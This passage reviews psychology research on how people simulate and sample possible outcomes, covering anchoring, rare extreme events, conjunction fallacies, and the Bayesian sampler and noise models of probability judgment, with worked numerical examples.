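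The students used longer paddles on the trials where their guesses about the ball's position were more scattered, with a correlation of 0.45. Single simulations could explain part of this, since a person who imagines just one path with two bounces can tell that the trial is hard. But a correlation of 0.23 remained after Smith and Vul removed the effects of distance and bounces. For individual students, the correlation between paddle length and the group's scatter averaged only 0.10, though it was positive for 32 of the 43. So most people seem to have a rough sense of the range of possible outcomes. Smith and Vul note that a few samples could provide this sense, but they leave open how people would extract it.

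The number of simulations may also depend on the task. In one version of their experiment, Hamrick and colleagues gave people two seconds to place a paddle, and their fitted model implied that people ran about 0.8 simulations per guess. Since people can't run a fraction of a simulation, they concluded that people had probably run one and that the model's noise was too large.

### Asking people to imagine

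If people base estimates on imagined outcomes, prompting them to imagine should change the estimates. Kirshner (2024), in *Visual simulation and subjective probability estimation*, tested this in three preregistered experiments. Participants estimated how often balls falling through a machine would land in each of a row of bins. In the first experiment, participants who first had to picture the outcome gave lower probabilities to the outer bins and higher ones to the bins around the middle than those who got no such prompt.

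That may have been an improvement, because the group without the prompt had spread its estimates too widely. In the second experiment, Kirshner changed the machine so that the balls spread out more evenly, and picturing the outcome made people less accurate. The supplement, *Visual Simulation and Subjective Probability Estimation*, gives the true chance of landing in an outermost bin as 12.2%. The group without the prompt estimated 12.0% on average, and the group with the prompt estimated 10.4%. The bin where a person had pictured the ball landing also predicted how they distributed their probabilities.

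In the third experiment, participants imagined several outcomes instead of one, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. People who imagined more varied outcomes gave less probability to the middle. This fits the idea that people in the first two experiments had relied too heavily on one imagined ball.

The experiments provide less evidence about what people do without a prompt. In the second experiment, these people were accurate on average, but each of them could still have relied on a few imagined balls, because their individual errors could have canceled out in the average.

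In a further study in the supplement, about 200 Americans predicted their sleep over the next 100 nights. Those who had first recalled the previous night in detail expected fewer nights of very short or very long sleep. This would extend the effect to remembered samples, but a check on the prompt came out backwards, with the group that didn't receive it reporting more mental imagery. The supplement still reports the check as a success.

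### When people use rules instead

Sometimes people can work out the answer without simulating. Smith, Dechter and colleagues asked players of their ball game to predict continuously whether a moving ball would hit a red or a green target first. In five of the 400 trials, the walls made one target impossible to reach and the other hard to reach. The simulation model's predictions stayed uncertain until late in these trials, but players became confident early on. They had apparently noticed that one target was closed off and reasoned that the ball must eventually hit the other.

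People may also give up on simulation when it takes too long. In *A Simulation-Heuristics Dual-Process Model for Intuitive Physics*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict the angle at which marbles would pour out of a container. A simulation model fit the answers in simple cases, but a linear rule fit better in cases that took longer than a certain time to simulate.

Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, found a similar mixture of rules and simulation when people judged which way a loaded balance beam would tip. Across five experiments, neither alone explained the answers, and the mixture changed with the kinds of beams people had come to expect. Smith and colleagues argue that people accept a simple rule, even a biased one, when the effort it saves outweighs the accuracy it loses.

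They also describe earlier research on water pouring from tilted cups. People usually make systematic errors on these questions, but they answer almost correctly if they first imagine tilting the cup. But in Kirshner's second experiment, imagining the outcome made the answers worse. This is probably because the cup question has one correct answer, which people can find with a single good simulation, while imagining one ball reveals little about where a hundred would land.

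According to *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), people can probably move only one imagined object at a time. This limit applies to objects within a simulation rather than to the number of simulations, but it is a problem for Battaglia and colleagues' model, which moves all ten blocks of a tower at once. People might cope by simulating only part of the scene. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022) proposed that people simulate only the parts that seem relevant. The model in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) starts with a ball and a goal, and adds an obstacle only when the simulated ball comes near it.

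It is less clear that these models apply to human affairs. Kahneman and Tversky gave 123 students a story about a Mr. Jones, who died when a truck hit his car at an intersection, and asked how his family would complete the thought "If only...". Many students changed his route or the time he left work, especially when that detail had been unusual for him. None suggested that he might have reached the intersection two or three seconds earlier, though a simulator that adds small random changes to positions and speeds would often produce that alternative. When people imagine what others might do, they seem to vary the story in larger and more meaningful steps, so results from experiments with balls and blocks may not carry over to predictions about a first meeting or a war.

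## Why stop after a few samples, and which ones come to mind?

The tower and ball experiments suggest that people imagine fewer than ten outcomes before they answer, and sometimes only one. Statisticians who use sampling to approximate a probability distribution usually draw hundreds or thousands of samples. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) argues that stopping so early can be the best policy.

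Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to that of an ideal Bayesian who knows how long cakes take. But individual answers varied widely, and the share of people giving each baking time roughly matched its probability, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei argued in 2008 that an account in which each person draws two samples is a different theory from the Bayesian one. Vul and colleagues replied that a Bayesian who is short of time might well draw two samples, or even one.

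### Few samples can be enough for a choice

Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. Given what she knows about the traffic, the better bet will turn out faster with probability p. She can't look up p, but she can imagine the traffic and see which route is faster. If she does this once and follows the result, she takes the better bet with probability p, so her chance of ending up on the faster route is p² + (1 − p)². With p = 0.7, that is 58%. If she imagines the traffic three times and goes with the majority, it is 61%. If she always took the better bet, it would be 70%.

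She doesn't know p in advance, so Vul and colleagues average over all its possible values, treating them as equally likely. The average of p² + (1 − p)² is 2/3. For any odd number of samples k, the majority is right with an average probability of

(3k + 5) / (4(k + 2))

This gives 66.7% for one sample, 70% for three and 71.4% for five. Perfect knowledge of p would give 75%, and a coin toss 50%, so the first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement over a coin toss. Further samples help mainly when p is between one half and one but close to neither. When p is close to one half, no number of samples helps much, and when p is close to one, the first sample is almost always right.

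Sampling also takes time. If acting on a decision takes one second and each sample takes a tenth of a second, the averages for 100 seconds are as follows.

| Samples per decision | Average accuracy | Decisions made | Right | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a coin toss) | 50% | 100 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 90.9 | 60.6 | 30.3 |
| 3 | 70% | 76.9 | 53.8 | 30.8 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 66.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 |

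One sample is clearly best when mistakes carry no penalty, but three are slightly better than one when the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer.

The best number of samples depends on how many fit into the time it takes to act. If mistakes carry no penalty, tossing a coin is best when fewer than three samples fit, one sample is best from three up to 39, and three samples are best from there up to 95. (Vul and colleagues write that sampling becomes worthwhile at two, but their formula gives three.) If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct answer, one sample is best up to nine, and three samples are best from there up to 25. Vul and colleagues guess that about ten samples fit in a typical experiment, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility takes a few hundred milliseconds.

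The conclusion hardly changes if the person can stop as soon as one option is far enough ahead. But when there are many options and each sample takes very little time, the best number of samples rises, reaching 75 in some of the cases Vul and colleagues calculated.

This argument applies to choices, but probability estimates need more samples. If the true probability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, someone who reports the proportion in n independent samples gets an average Brier score of 1/6 + 1/(6n). With one sample that is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. She needs at least three samples to beat 0.25. Vul and colleagues accept that people seem to draw more samples when judging how likely something is.

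If people weigh time against accuracy, they should also take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues looked for this in 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay off. If one option pays 70% of the time, the best policy is to choose it every time. People often choose it only about 70% of the time, which is called probability matching and is what one sample per guess would produce. The more money people stood to lose by matching, the more samples they seemed to use, with a correlation of 0.61. The studies also differed in other ways, so money may not explain the whole correlation.

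### When a rare outcome matters most

The calculation assumes that all right answers are equally good and all mistakes equally bad. It fails when one unlikely outcome outweighs all the others, and Vul and colleagues give Russian roulette as an example. With one bullet in six chambers, a person who imagines a single pull of the trigger will imagine surviving five times out of six. Even someone who imagines three pulls will imagine surviving all of them 58% of the time.

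Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, calculate that she would need 51 samples to refuse the game at least 99.99% of the time. For a one-in-a-million disaster, such as a fatal crash on a motorcycle ride without a helmet, she would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of thinking of it.

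Their solution is that important outcomes come to mind more often than their probability warrants. In this model, utility-weighted sampling, the chance of thinking of an outcome o is proportional to

p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where p(o) is the outcome's probability, u(o) is its utility (how good or bad it is) and ū is the average utility of past outcomes in similar situations. Lieder and colleagues derived this from the sampling rule that makes estimates of an option's average utility vary least. If death has a utility of minus one billion and the thrill of surviving has a utility of one, a single sample will be the bullet more than 99.99% of the time.

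Simply averaging such samples would make every risk look terrible, so the model gives each one a weight of 1/|u(o) − ū|. Take a bet with a 90% chance of winning £1 and a 10% chance of losing £27, and let utility equal money and ū equal zero. The loss comes to mind 75% of the time, because 0.1 × 27 is three times 0.9 × 1. Suppose someone draws four samples, three losses and one win. Each loss has a weight of 1/27 and the win has a weight of 1, so the weighted average is

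(3 × (1/27) × (−27) + 1 × 1) / (3/27 + 1) = −1.80

which is exactly what the bet costs on average.

With few samples, the correction is incomplete. If she draws only two, there is a 56% chance that both are losses, and then she can't learn from them that a win was possible, however they are weighted. Averaged over all the pairs she might draw, her estimate of the chance of losing is 58%, while the true chance is 10%. But her decisions are better than they would be if outcomes came to mind in proportion to their probability. The model accepts a bet if good outcomes come to mind more often than bad ones, so with one sample she would turn down this losing bet 75% of the time, rather than 10%.

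Lieder and colleagues suggest that extreme experiences leave stronger memory traces, so a person can think of a very bad outcome without first knowing how bad it is. If ū is zero, a gambler's 1,345 losses of $1 have a combined strength of 1,345, and a single $1,000 win has a strength of 1,000. The win would then come to mind 43% of the time, even though recall depends only on the strength of the traces and not on what each memory contains.

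To test the model, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. People tended to overestimate events more when they rated them as more extreme. The rank correlation between overestimation and extremity was 0.46 across events, but only 0.14 across individual judgments. Their average estimate was about 160 times too high for murder, ten times too high for suicide, and slightly too low for headaches. They did not overestimate major injuries and illnesses, although they rated them 85 out of 100 for extremity.

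Murder is also rare and gets a lot of news coverage, and either could explain why people overestimate it. Experiments by Ludvig, Madan and Spetch avoid this problem by using outcomes that occur equally often. People still recalled the extreme outcomes more, overestimated how often they had happened and gave them too much weight when choosing.

Being extreme does not fully make up for being rare, however. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment in which people learned about gambles by experience. They chose as if rare outcomes were even rarer than they were, which is what small samples would produce. The effect was weaker when the rare outcome was also extreme, but rarity mattered considerably more than extremity. How much people favor extreme outcomes may also depend on how much time they have to decide, as it does in a rival model from *Over-representation of Extreme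 Events in Decision-Making*.

### When each sample depends on the last

The calculations so far treat samples as independent, but one thought tends to lead to a similar one. Successive samples in Markov chain Monte Carlo are also similar, because the method moves in small steps between nearby possibilities. The starting point no longer matters after many steps, but it still affects the estimate of a person who stops early.

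Stopping after a few samples may explain anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman gave people a visibly random number and asked whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations. People then estimated the true percentage, and their estimates leaned towards the random number. In the sampling account, the chain of samples starts at the number in the question and ends before it has moved far enough away.

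Suppose that in a simplified chain the random number is 70, the person's knowledge points to 30, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap on average. After five steps she is at about 54, and after 20 she is at about 35. More steps would bring her closer to 30, but Vul and colleagues cite an argument by Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman that because each step takes time, stopping after a few is optimal even though it leaves the estimate biased.

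If anchoring comes from unfinished chains, people who can take fewer steps should show more of it. Castillo and colleagues describe a study by Bruckner and colleagues in which people moved a bucket to catch bags dropped by a helicopter hidden behind clouds. Children and older adults tend to anchor more in such tasks. In Bruckner and colleagues' model, this is because they have fewer mental resources and so draw fewer samples at a time. The findings fit the account, but the researchers didn't observe the samples directly.

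The starting point can also come from examples in the question. People judge a category to be more probable when the question mentions typical members of it, and less probable when it mentions unusual ones. The examples should make no difference, since "baby bottles and other bottles made of glass", for instance, describes the same set as "bottles made of glass". But a chain that starts at a typical example is already among the likely possibilities and finds more of them nearby, while one that starts at an unusual example spends its first steps among unlikely ones. Independent samples could not produce this effect, because they have no starting point.

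When people try to produce independent samples, they still seem to produce a chain. Castillo and colleagues asked people to name a series of heights as if drawing them out of a hat. The heights were supposed to follow the population distribution in one condition and to be equally likely in the other. People matched the distributions well, but successive heights were too close together and kept rising or falling for too long.

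They also almost never gave the same height twice in a row. The simplest Markov chain algorithm repeats itself whenever it rejects a move, so it can't easily explain this. Castillo and colleagues compared six sampling algorithms, and the best fit was a more elaborate one that runs several chains at once and tends to keep moving in the same direction. People may also avoid repeats because repeats don't look random to them, in which case the sequences partly reflect their ideas about chance.

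### One process for many kinds of answer

Most theories of judgment cover one kind of response, such as choices or probability estimates. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) uses a single chain of samples to explain six kinds. The samples are autocorrelated, meaning that each resembles the ones before it.

Suppose 24 dots flash on a screen and someone has to decide whether there were more than 25. The numbers that come to her mind are 23, 26, 24 and 23. If she stops when one answer is ahead by two, she says no after the fourth sample. Her response time depends on how long it took to draw the four samples. Her confidence is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%, where the extra counts come from a prior that keeps small samples from producing extreme answers. If she then has to estimate the number of dots, she uses her latest sample and says 23.

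If her first two samples had agreed, she would have stopped and been 75% confident. If she had needed 100 samples to reach a lead of 51 to 49, she would have been 51% confident. The model therefore predicts that people are more confident in decisions they make quickly, which is true when the tasks are equally difficult.

The model also predicts when comparing a quantity with a boundary will pull a later estimate towards the boundary and when it will push the estimate away. In an experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people first compared a number of dots, between 21 and 30, with a boundary and then estimated the number. When the boundary was 75.5, estimates shifted towards it, which is ordinary anchoring. When it was 25.5, they shifted away. Zhu and colleagues attribute the shift away to the stopping rule, because people stop sampling only when most of their samples are on one side of the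 boundary and then reuse those samples for the estimate.

Sampling can also explain why people's ranges are far too narrow when they have to give one that they are 60% sure contains the answer. In the model, a person with five samples orders them and reports the second and fourth. Five independent samples divide the possible values into six parts, which are equally probable on average. The second and fourth enclose two of these parts, so her "60%" range has only a one in three chance of containing the answer. If someone else suggests a range, she can report the proportion of her samples that fall inside it, which is correct on average. People's probability estimates for suggested ranges are in fact fairly well calibrated.

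Zhu and colleagues list 22 known effects and compare the full model with versions that each lack one part. Only the full model accounts for all 22. Without dependence between samples, the model doesn't produce anchoring or explain why people's mistakes tend to be slower than their right answers on hard tasks. Dependence can explain the slow mistakes because a chain can stay in one region for a while, which makes the evidence weaker on some trials, and decisions based on weak evidence are slower and more often wrong. Without the stopping rule, the model doesn't push estimates away from a nearby boundary.

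These results match the direction of an effect, and Zhu and colleagues did not try to fit its exact size. They also did not simulate the effects of typical and unusual examples. They expect the model to reproduce these effects because earlier chain models did, but a simulation would need further assumptions about which examples are close to each other in a person's mind.

### How many samples do people draw?

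If estimates come from samples, we can use the standard error formula to work out the sample size from how much the estimates vary. Suppose someone answers the same question many times, and her estimates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The sample size is p(1 − p) divided by the variance, where p is the average estimate. That gives 0.25/0.04, or about six samples per estimate.

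The formula also predicts that estimates vary most around 50% and least near 0 and 100%, as human estimates do. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* that a theory with a fixed calculation plus random error of constant size would not predict this pattern. Sanborn and colleagues describe other evidence that the variation arises while people are thinking. In an experiment that repeated identical trials, about two thirds of people's departures from ideal reasoning varied randomly between repetitions, even after allowing for errors in seeing the stimuli and in responding.

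*How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* (Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) estimates that people draw fewer than ten samples when they judge a probability. The result was similar under a model in which people adjust their estimates with a prior and one in which they miscount some of their samples. An earlier method, which compared the whole spread of answers with each model's predictions, had given implausibly large numbers.

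These figures depend on what else affects the variance. A prior that pulls every estimate towards 50% reduces the variance, so ignoring it makes the sample look larger than it is. With a prior that adds one count to each side, someone who draws five samples would appear to draw about ten. The later paper by Sundh and colleagues estimates the pull and the sample size together, and still finds small samples.

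Reusing samples causes a similar problem. Vul and colleagues asked people to guess the prices of a diamond ring and other products several times each. Each person's guesses were much closer together than the actual prices were. People might have kept thinking of the same few rings, or they might have had a fixed but mistaken idea of what rings cost. In other studies, a person's first and second guesses were less alike when there was a delay between them, which suggests that forgetting the first samples lets people draw new ones.

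Dependence between samples also reduces the information each one adds. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, a sample from the chain carried about a sixth as much information as an independent one, so an estimate of five independent samples could mean a chain of about 30 steps. "Fewer than ten" describes how much information a judgment contains, and the number of thoughts behind it could be larger.

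Sampling models also predict that people will give steadier answers about subjects they can sample more easily. Li and Powell (2025), in *Mental Sampling in Social Judgment*, asked people to judge the probability of everyday behaviors, such as being late. As predicted, judgments about themselves varied less than judgments about an acquaintance. But the time people had spent with the other person was only weakly related to how much their answers varied. If the samples were all memories, more time together should have provided more of them. Li and Powell conclude that people may not rely only on memory. They could also be simulating behavior, but the results are consistent with people simply knowing their own habits better.

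### Are these theories too flexible?

A theorist who can choose the sampling algorithm, the number of samples, the starting point and the stopping rule could probably reproduce almost any mistake. Explaining anchoring requires a short chain, and explaining why people overestimate the likelihood of disasters requires samples that favor extreme outcomes. Sundh and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper that many sampling models work only if the sample is particularly small or particularly large. A model that needs one sample for one task and hundreds for another would explain very little.

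Measuring the sample size separately is one way to limit this freedom. Another is to use the same parameters for every simulation, as Zhu and colleagues did. They add that the exact algorithm rarely matters, because almost any chain of small steps gives the same predictions. Only the long-range patterns in people's successive estimates required a specific algorithm.

This is a good answer to the charge of picking an algorithm to suit each result, but it also means we can't tell from most of the 22 effects which algorithm people use. Theorists also still have some freedom in choosing the procedure, since the model draws a fixed number of samples for probability estimates but uses a stopping rule for choices. The model draws samples in proportion to their probability, while utility-weighted sampling favors extreme outcomes. A theorist who uses both needs to say in advance when each applies.

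A stricter test would connect sample size to another measurable trait of the person. Liu tried this in *Connecting the sample size of mental sampling with working memory capacity* by asking people to rank two events and their opposites by probability. Anyone who ranks rain above wind should rank "no rain" below "no wind", and people who draw more samples should break this rule less often. People with a larger working memory followed the rule more often when the events were very likely or very unlikely, but not when the probabilities were close to 50%. Liu's sampling model seems to predict this difference, though the result could have other explanations.

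## Why do estimates built from few samples break the rules of probability?

Some of Liu's participants broke the rules of probability by ranking two events in a way that was inconsistent with how they ranked the events' opposites. The best-known violation is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1983. They told people about a woman called Linda, who sounded very much like a feminist and not at all like a bank teller. People typically rated "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

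Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, review experiments that ruled out reading "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Most of these experiments still found the conjunction fallacy. How often it occurs depends heavily on the events. *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, by Costello, Watts and Fisher, reports that some conjunctions produce it in more than 85% of cases and others in fewer than 10%. It is most common when one part is likely and the other unlikely, as with Linda.

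People also avoid extreme estimates, a pattern known as conservatism. Costello and Watts (2018), in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, cite studies in which people overestimated what was rare and underestimated what was common, whether they were judging how often events happened in a video game they had played, how often symbols appeared in a sequence, or how common various causes of death were.

### Why counting is not enough

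A person who simply reports the proportion in her mental samples would not be conservative on average. If it rains on a share p of the days she might recall, each recalled day is rainy with probability p, so her estimates average p whether she recalls five days or five thousand. A small sample makes her estimates vary more but doesn't push them towards the middle.

Individual estimates can still contradict each other. Suppose the chance of rain is 10%, the chance of rain with wind is 8%, and someone recalls a separate set of five days for each question. Her estimate for rain with wind will be higher than her estimate for rain 22% of the time, lower 29% of the time, and equal otherwise. In the first case, chance has produced a conjunction fallacy. As long as both questions get the same number of samples, chance can't produce the fallacy more than half the time, and it can't make her average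 estimate for rain with wind higher than her average for rain. If she used the same five days for both questions, she would never commit the fallacy.

### Misreading some of the samples

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people count samples correctly but misread some of them. In their model, called probability theory plus noise, people mistake each sample for its opposite with probability d, such as by counting a rainy day as dry or a dry day as rainy. The probability d is the same for both kinds of day and is below one half.

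Imagine 100 recalled days, 90 of them rainy, with d at 10%. She correctly reads 81 of the rainy days as rainy and mistakes one of the ten dry days for a rainy one. That makes 82 days, so her estimate is 82%. She loses more rainy days than she gains because there are more of them to misread. In general, the average estimate is

(1 − d) × p + d × (1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

For an event with a probability of 10%, the same noise gives 18%. Noise with no bias of its own thus produces conservatism.

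To explain the conjunction fallacy, Costello and Watts add that people misread conjunctions more often, with probability d + Δd. Their reason is that a judgment combining two error-prone readings contains more error than either reading alone. The average estimate for "A and B" is then higher than the average estimate for B if

Δd × (1 − 2P(A and B)) > (1 − 2d) × (P(B) − P(A and B))

Suppose the probability of rain is 10%, the probability of rain with wind is 8%, and the misreading rate d is 10%. If the misreading rate is two percentage points higher for rain with wind, the average estimate for rain with wind will be slightly higher than the one for rain. This error is more likely when one event rarely happens without the other. For example, if Linda is almost certainly a feminist, there is only a tiny chance that she is a bank teller but not a feminist. The model therefore predicts the most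 fallacies when a likely event is joined to an unlikely one.

### Adjusting the count with a prior

The Bayesian sampler of Zhu and colleagues produces the same pattern without any misreading. In this model, a person combines her count with a prior expectation about probabilities in general. The prior is a symmetric beta distribution, Beta(β, β), which has the same effect as adding β imaginary cases to each side of the count. If S of her N samples are rainy, her estimate is

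(S + β) / (N + 2β)

S is Np on average, so her average estimate is

(Np + β) / (N + 2β)

Setting β = 1 treats all probabilities as equally likely before sampling. With five samples, an event with a true probability of 0.9 then gets an average estimate of 5.5/7, or about 0.786.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that people draw fewer samples for a conjunction, because they have to check two things about each one. If rain has a probability of 0.10 and gets five samples, its average estimate is 1.5/7, or 0.214. If rain with wind has a probability of 0.08 and gets two samples, its average estimate is 1.16/4, or 0.29. The conjunction is less likely but gets the higher estimate, because the prior has more influence on a smaller sample. Smaller samples would also explain why people's estimates of conjunctions vary more than their estimates of single events.

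The adjustment makes estimates more accurate on average. If all true probabilities are equally likely and β = 1, her average Brier score is 1/6 + 1/(6(N + 2)). With one sample, her score is 0.22, compared with 0.33 for the raw proportion.

For single events and conjunctions, as well as disjunctions ("A or B"), the two models predict exactly the same averages if

d = β / (N + 2β)

In the example, five samples correspond to a misreading rate of 1/7 and two samples to a rate of 1/4. But conservatism is a side effect of faulty memory in one model and a sensible correction for having so little evidence in the other.

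### Sums that should come to zero

Costello and Watts tested their model with probability identities, which are sums of estimates that must equal zero if the estimates are coherent. For example, the probability of rain with wind plus the probability of rain without wind, minus the probability of rain, has to be zero. Under the Bayesian sampler, with N samples for every question, the average is

[N × P(A and B) + β + N × P(A and not B) + β − N × P(A) − β] / (N + 2β)

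The true probabilities cancel, but one β is left over, so the sum is β/(N + 2β). With β = 1 and five samples, that is 1/7, or 0.143. The noise model predicts the same violation because d equals β/(N + 2β). Each estimate includes an extra d, so the amount left over depends on how many estimates are added and how many are subtracted.

| Sum that should be zero | Added | Subtracted | Average violation | With β = 1, N = 5 |
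|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | 2 | 1 | d | 0.143 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 3 | 1 | 2d | 0.286 |

If conjunctions get fewer samples, the second sum is even further from zero. It is 0.336 when rain has a probability of 0.10 and gets five samples, and each conjunction gets two.

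These predictions are unusually specific because they cover both the rules people will follow on average and the rules they will break. In a series of experiments, mostly about the weather, Costello, Watts and others found that the first sum was close to zero on average, while sums like the other two were reliably positive. This is hard to explain if people use rules of thumb unrelated to probability theory, because then there is no reason for the errors to cancel in one sum and not in another.

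### Where the two models disagree

The models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a frosty day is also icy. In the noise model, a person recalls days of all kinds, picks out those she reads as frosty, and counts how many of these she also reads as icy. In the Bayesian sampler, she recalls only frosty days and estimates the chance of ice as she would any other probability.

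Suppose that 10% of days are frosty, 10% are icy and 8% are both, so 80% of frosty days are icy. A person who recalls these days and misreads each feature independently with probability d = 1/7 will count about 21% of them as frosty. Most of those days were not frosty, so her average estimate of the chance that a frosty day is icy is only 38%. The Bayesian sampler, with five samples and β = 1, gives an average estimate of (5 × 0.8 + 1)/7, or 71%.

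This difference shows up in a further identity:

P(icy | frosty) × P(frosty) + P(icy | not frosty) × P(not frosty) − P(icy) = 0

In the noise model, this sum is always zero on average because the two products add up to the share of days she reads as icy. In the Bayesian sampler, it is 0.063 for these numbers. For two common events that tend to occur together, the Bayesian sampler predicts a negative sum.

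Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people at the University of Warwick about icy and frosty weather in England, which is rare, and about "normal" and "typical" weather, which is common. Each person answered 20 questions about each pair, three times. They checked four identities of this kind for each pair. All four were positive for icy and frosty, and three were negative for normal and typical, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. The Bayesian sampler also fit the average answers best for 40 of the 59 people, while the noise model fit best for 18 and plain counting for one.

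In a second experiment, 84 people judged less closely related pairs, such as cold and rainy weather. The same identities were near zero, which is consistent with both models because the Bayesian sampler predicts only small deviations for such pairs. The Bayesian sampler fit better for 52 of the 84 people.

The evidence was less clear when Zhu and colleagues looked at the whole spread of each person's answers. The Bayesian sampler did better if they assumed at most 17 samples per judgment. With larger samples its advantage disappeared, and in the second experiment the noise model fit more people. They also concede that a noise model in which people recall only frosty days would predict the same averages as the Bayesian sampler for every question, so averages can't show whether conservatism comes from misreading or from a prior.

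### How much repeated answers vary

Sundh and colleagues showed that the variance of repeated answers can separate the two explanations. If an event never happens, someone who misreads samples will still sometimes count one by mistake, so her estimates vary and average above zero. Someone who adjusts with a prior always counts zero and makes the same adjustment, so her estimates are also above zero but don't vary. With five samples and d = 1/7, both average 14%, but the standard deviation is about 16 percentage points in the first case and zero in the second.

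More generally, let m be the average of a person's repeated answers to a question. In the noise model, misreading happens before the count, so each sample counts towards the event with probability m. The usual formula for a proportion applies:

variance = m(1 − m) / N

In the Bayesian sampler, the prior squeezes the estimates together after the count, which reduces the variance to

variance = (m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)) / N

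Both formulas give a variance that forms an arch, highest at 50%. In the noise model the arch reaches zero at 0 and 100%, while in the Bayesian sampler it reaches zero before the ends of the scale. If we plot the variance against m(1 − m), both models predict a straight line with slope 1/N. The line passes through zero in the noise model and starts below zero in the Bayesian sampler.

Sundh and colleagues fitted such lines to the two weather experiments and to two new ones with 69 and 111 participants. In the last one, participants judged single future events, such as an early general election in the UK. All four lines started below zero, and their slopes implied about three to seven samples per judgment.

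The fitted values of β were between 0.24 and 0.35, so the prior is weaker than in the examples with β = 1. In the first experiment d was 0.076, so an event with a probability of 0.9 would get an average estimate of 0.84. A prior with β below one also puts most of its weight on probabilities near 0 or 100%. The fitted prior's shape closely matches the frequencies of probability phrases in the British National Corpus, which Stewart, Chater and Brown used for decision by sampling. A curve fitted to those frequencies has a β of 0.27.

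Typing errors and misunderstood questions add variance, so they would hide the effect rather than create it. In simulations, the method found the adjustment in all 100 data sets that contained it and in none of those that didn't. But the evidence comes mainly from groups. With only three answers per question, the line started significantly below zero for 76 of the 323 participants. The result also doesn't rule out misreading, which moves a person's answers along the arch without changing its shape. People may both misread some samples and use a prior. Models in which people represent probabilities as noisy log odds can also produce the same arch, though only with certain parameter values.

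### Does coherence make people accurate?

The Bayesian sampler makes estimates more accurate but less coherent. This seems odd because perfectly accurate estimates are always coherent, and for any incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set is provably more accurate however events turn out.

The estimates are incoherent because people adjust each one separately. With β = 1, someone adds one imaginary case when she judges rain with wind and one when she judges rain without wind, but only one when she judges rain. To be coherent, she would have to add two for rain, so she would need a different formula for each type of question. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people use a single formula because it is often unclear whether a question is about a single event or a conjunction.

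Comparing people gives a different picture, because those who draw more samples should be both more accurate and more coherent. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* with 45 people who had never played poker, 37 occasional players and 186 members of an online community for professional players. Participants estimated how often combinations would turn up in 1,000 deals of three cards. The questions came in sets of three that covered every possibility, such as three cards of the same suit, two of the same suit, or three different suits, so each set of estimates should have added up to 1,000. The study also included an equivalent task with colored balls in an urn.

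The researchers measured coherence on one set of questions and accuracy on another, because measuring both on the same answers can create a correlation even when people answer at random. Of the 30 correlations in each group, 25 were significantly positive among the novices, 16 among the occasional players and 27 among the experts, and none was significantly negative. The experts were more coherent and more accurate. But poker experience did not explain the link between coherence and accuracy within each group, and the experts did equally well with cards and with balls.

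A simulation in which some people draw one sample and others draw ten reproduced the pattern. It could also explain why a survey of 125 economists about prostate cancer found no link. For those questions, the model predicted a correlation of only 0.09, which a survey of that size would detect about one time in five. The researchers chose the sample sizes to match their own data, so the simulation shows only that sampling could explain the link. In the model, a doctor who learns the true frequencies of a disease but still draws only a few samples will become more accurate without becoming more coherent.

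### A rival based on quantum probability

Huang and colleagues pose the strongest challenge to these models. They argue that the probabilities in people's minds may not follow the ordinary rules in the first place. Their quantum sequential sampler uses the mathematics of quantum theory to represent a person's state of mind as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that direction.

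A flat drawing can show how this produces the conjunction fallacy. Suppose that after someone reads about Linda, the "feminist" direction is 30 degrees from the arrow and the "bank teller" direction is 75 degrees from it, on the same side. The probability of "feminist" is cos²(30°), or 75%, and that of "bank teller" is cos²(75°), or about 7%. To judge the conjunction, the person projects the arrow first onto "feminist" and then onto "bank teller", which is 45 degrees further. The result is 0.75 × cos²(45°), or 37.5%, which is higher than the 7% for "bank teller" alone because thinking of Linda as a feminist first makes it easier to think of her as a feminist bank teller.

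An earlier quantum model from 2011 used only this geometry and assumed that people consider the likelier part first. Costello and colleagues tested it against the noise model in four experiments. When one event causes another, the quantum model predicts the fallacy only for the caused event, but it occurred equally often for both. People also violated identities that the quantum model predicts they will follow. The new model allows a person's probabilities to be anywhere between fully classical and fully quantum, and adds a sampling process with no fixed number of samples that turns them into a rating. It is therefore an alternative to the Bayesian sampler that still relies on sampling.

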